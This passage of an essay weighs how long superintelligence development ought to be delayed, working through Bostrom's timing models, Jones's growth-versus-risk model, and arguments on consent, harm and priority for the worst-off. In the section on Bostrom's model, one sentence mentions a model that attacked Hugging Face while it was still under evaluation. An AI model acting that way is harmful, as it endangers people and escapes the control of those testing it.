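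Counting life-years instead of deaths would reduce the second column further. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while people killed in a catastrophe would lose about 40 years of life on average. If each death that AI prevented gave someone 15 more years, the required cut at a 10 percent risk would fall from 0.034 to about 0.013 percentage points.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers only a catastrophe that kills everyone. It can be extended to smaller ones by multiplying each one's probability by the share of people it would kill. For example, lowering the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 7 percentage points is worth about as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 0.7 percentage points. This method doesn't account for harms other than death. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that if a few powerful people controlled the AI, everyone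 else might live in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying.

The rule also doesn't establish whether a delay would lower the risk at all. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Research could move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. If no disaster followed a call for a pause, people might ignore the next warning. He is least worried about a leading company pausing to use its lead for safety work, because that pause would end when a rival caught up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most.

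If a one-year pause is equally likely to lower a 10 percent risk to 8 percent, leave it unchanged or raise it to 11 percent, it lowers the risk by an average of 0.33 percentage points, to 9.67 percent. That reduction is too small to justify the pause if AI would end all deaths, but it is about ten times what is needed if AI would prevent 5 percent of them.

Bostrom expects medical breakthroughs from AI that falls just short of full human ability to lower death rates slowly, because treatments need trials and then years to spread. This lag doesn't by itself reduce the deaths a delay would cause. If cures reached everyone ten years after AI arrived, delaying AI by a year would still delay the cures by a year, and another year of preventable deaths would follow. A delay would cause fewer deaths only if people could make up lost time, for instance by preparing clinics and trials during the pause,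 much as Pfizer made vaccine doses while it waited for authorization.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom asks which launch date would give people the most years of life. He counts only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that if the launch goes well, everyone will permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

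If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching is better when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, and 1,400 and 40 are the years of life people could expect with a safe superintelligence and without one. That holds for any risk below 97 percent. The limit is this high because superintelligence is assumed to add so many years. If it added only 20, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

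Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Expected years of life from a launch at time t are

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The yearly death rates before and after the launch are m₀ and m₁, p₀ is the risk today, and r is the rate at which it falls.

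| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, 20% risk today | Best wait, 50% risk today | Launch at once if risk is below (Bostrom's death rate) | Launch at once if risk is below (actual death rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little.

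The last column corrects the death rate. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of them die each year, which would be about 205 million people, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The real rate is low because so many people are young, and it will rise as they age. A constant 2.5 percent moves deaths from later decades into the next few years, which makes short delays look more than three times as deadly as they are. With realistic death rates, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

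The correction matters less in his fuller versions. One of them discounts future years at 3 percent and treats life after a successful launch as twice as good, so waiting also delays a better life. If the risk falls by a tenth a year, the threshold for launching at once is 25 percent with his death rate and 16 percent with the real one. A later version allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth a year, the best time to launch in that version is after 8.4 years, when launching would still have a one in five chance of killing everyone.

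Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have a finished system to study, so the time to pause is between building it and releasing it widely. In his scenarios, the risk during such a pause falls at 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, at 25 percent a year for another year, more slowly for five years, and very slowly after that. The best pauses mostly last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points where he assumed progress would slow down, so we learn little from these lengths. The argument for a late pause doesn't depend on them, but it does require that researchers can study a dangerous system safely, and the model that attacked Hugging Face this year was under evaluation at the time.

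In another version, researchers test the finished system as they work on it. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk of killing everyone, so at a 20 percent risk it passes four times out of five. The best plan is then to launch if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. Compared with a pause of fixed length, this makes the average wait up to two years shorter in some scenarios and up to two years longer in others. Drug approval also makes release depend on test results.

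Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position "abhorrent". Other critics object that Bostrom barely considers other ways to extend life. He does show that medical progress without superintelligence would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die during it, but he never estimates how likely that progress is.

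### People who are not yet born

The most common objection is that Bostrom ignores future generations. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and was working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He added that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that governments favour the living, but said that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived out their life happily.

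Even a modest concern for future generations justifies a longer delay. Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and their life expectancy would be 1,008 years instead of 1,120. Every launch date in Bostrom's basic table moved back by at least four years. Concern for future generations also changes the break-even rule. About 12 billion people will probably be born over the next century. If their lives count as much as those of people alive now, the required cut in a 10 percent risk falls from 0.69 to 0.28 percentage points, even if AI would end all deaths.

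In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He calculated that each second of delay loses more than 100 trillion potential lives if humanity eventually settles other star systems. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas extinction loses all of it. He also recognised that anyone who cares only about people already alive has a reason to hurry if those people might live to enjoy the results. So the two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count.

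Even someone who gives great weight to the future can't wait forever, because something else might wipe out humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed that risk against the risk of launching. Waiting is best as long as another year would raise the chance of a safe launch by more than the chance that something else causes extinction that year. This is the break-even rule with m as the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If m is one in a thousand, a year's delay has to lower a 10 percent risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people should accept a higher risk.

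### Growth instead of lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones instead asked how much risk people should accept to become richer. In his main example, each year of using AI raises living standards by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He assumes people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk of death is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that ratio is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them but they would still lose everything by dying. In the simplest version, it rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people would be 55 times richer, but there is a one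 in three chance that they would have died. If the pleasure from extra money fades faster, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio is only 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so they should never start.

Jones therefore finds a strong case for caution among people who already live comfortably. The case weakens a lot when he lets AI lower death rates as well, because the risk and the benefit are then both measured in lives. People arguing about whether to slow AI often mix economic benefits with longer lives. Expected profits or higher incomes justify much less risk than an end to ageing would, and nobody has shown that AI can end ageing.

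### Harm or forgone benefit

The break-even rule counts a death caused by delay the same as a death caused by AI. Many people would say a regulator who delays a cure only withholds a benefit, while a company that releases a deadly product does harm.

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan rejects this distinction for drugs. In *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) she argues that patients have a right to take medicines that no regulator has approved. In her view, officials who stop a dying patient from buying a drug from a willing company are blocking a rescue, which is closer to killing than to letting someone die. She would keep agencies like the FDA as advisers that certify drugs but can't ban the rest.

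Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* had a similar argument. One said that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress, and compared the government to someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Another answered that delayed progress is a forgone benefit rather than a harm, since a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has harmed nobody, and people have no right to the results of research that hasn't been done. The first commenter replied that retiring is a choice, whereas a pause stops willing researchers by force.

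That reply is right about force, and it makes Flanigan's argument strong for finished products. If a tool that reads medical scans works and a hospital wants to buy it, a regulator who forbids the sale for no good reason is responsible for the resulting deaths. The gun comparison fits a pause in research less well, because no surgeon, operation or patient exists yet.

Flanigan's patients also take the risk themselves. She argues that nobody should overrule an adult's decision about her own body, which gives a company no right to endanger strangers. Stopping an ambulance is normally terrible, but a police officer may stop one that is about to drive through a crowd. Whether a pause in AI is more like the first case or the second depends on how dangerous AI is, so the distinction between harm and forgone benefit can't settle the matter alone. It can affect the burden of proof. Someone who forcibly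 blocks a probable rescue should provide good evidence of danger, and someone who wants to expose the public to a possible disaster should provide good evidence of safety.

### Who agrees to the risk?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery, but a surgical patient consents to the operation and risks only her own life. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the comparison leaves out what the patient wants and lets a planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision in surgery too, and that his calculation could inform it. He expects that the real decision about superintelligence will not come from a fully legitimate process, whatever philosophers recommend.

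The people who would bear the risk have very different interests. Suppose again that AI would end all deaths and that the risk today is 10 percent. A 20-year-old with a 0.1 percent chance of dying this year should want to wait a year if that would lower the risk to 9.9 percent. An 80-year-old with a 6 percent chance of dying should want to wait only if the risk would fall below 4.3 percent. A cancer patient with an even chance of living through the year should not want to wait, however safe AI becomes. People also differ in the benefits they want or expect. In Bostrom's simplest model, someone who doesn't want a longer life but expects superintelligence to make life twice as good should accept a risk of up to 50 percent, rather than 97 percent. Someone who expects neither a longer life nor a better one should accept no risk.

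Unanimous consent is therefore impossible. Either choice would be imposed on someone who has not agreed to it, the cancer patient if the launch is delayed or the 20-year-old if it goes ahead. Medicine usually lets each person choose. That works for a patient who wants an experimental drug or a passenger in a driverless taxi, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence. Elected governments have a better claim than company executives to make such a decision, though no government represents the people in other countries who would share the risk.

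### Priority for the worst-off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a disaster, have more to gain from success, and are the least able to wait. If the people who would die during a year's delay count three times as much as everyone else, the delay has to cut the risk from 10 percent to 7.9 percent to be justified. With equal weights, a cut to 9.3 percent would be enough.

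How long a delay is justified depends heavily on who counts as badly off. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at about 70, so that dying earlier is a misfortune and any later years are a bonus. That idea would shift priority to the young and favour a longer wait. One of his reasons for rejecting it is that people value late life more than outsiders assume. In a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

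Bostrom's argument also depends on everyone getting the benefits. If only about 3,000 billionaires received the 1,400-year life, a scenario one commenter raised, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be roughly one in 80,000. That case is extreme, but slow access for the poor is normal. Rich countries began using combinations of HIV drugs in 1996, and most Africans who needed them were still waiting eight years later.

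The poor would also suffer most from many disasters short of extinction. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, the death rate in India was many times that of northern Europe. An AI-assisted pandemic would probably hit hardest where there are few hospitals and no money for vaccines. Giving priority to the worst-off therefore makes both excessive delay and excessive haste look worse, and it favours speed only if new treatments reach poor patients soon after rich ones. If treatments would normally reach poor patients ten years later, a one-year pause that governments used to shorten the gap by two years would get treatments to them a year sooner.
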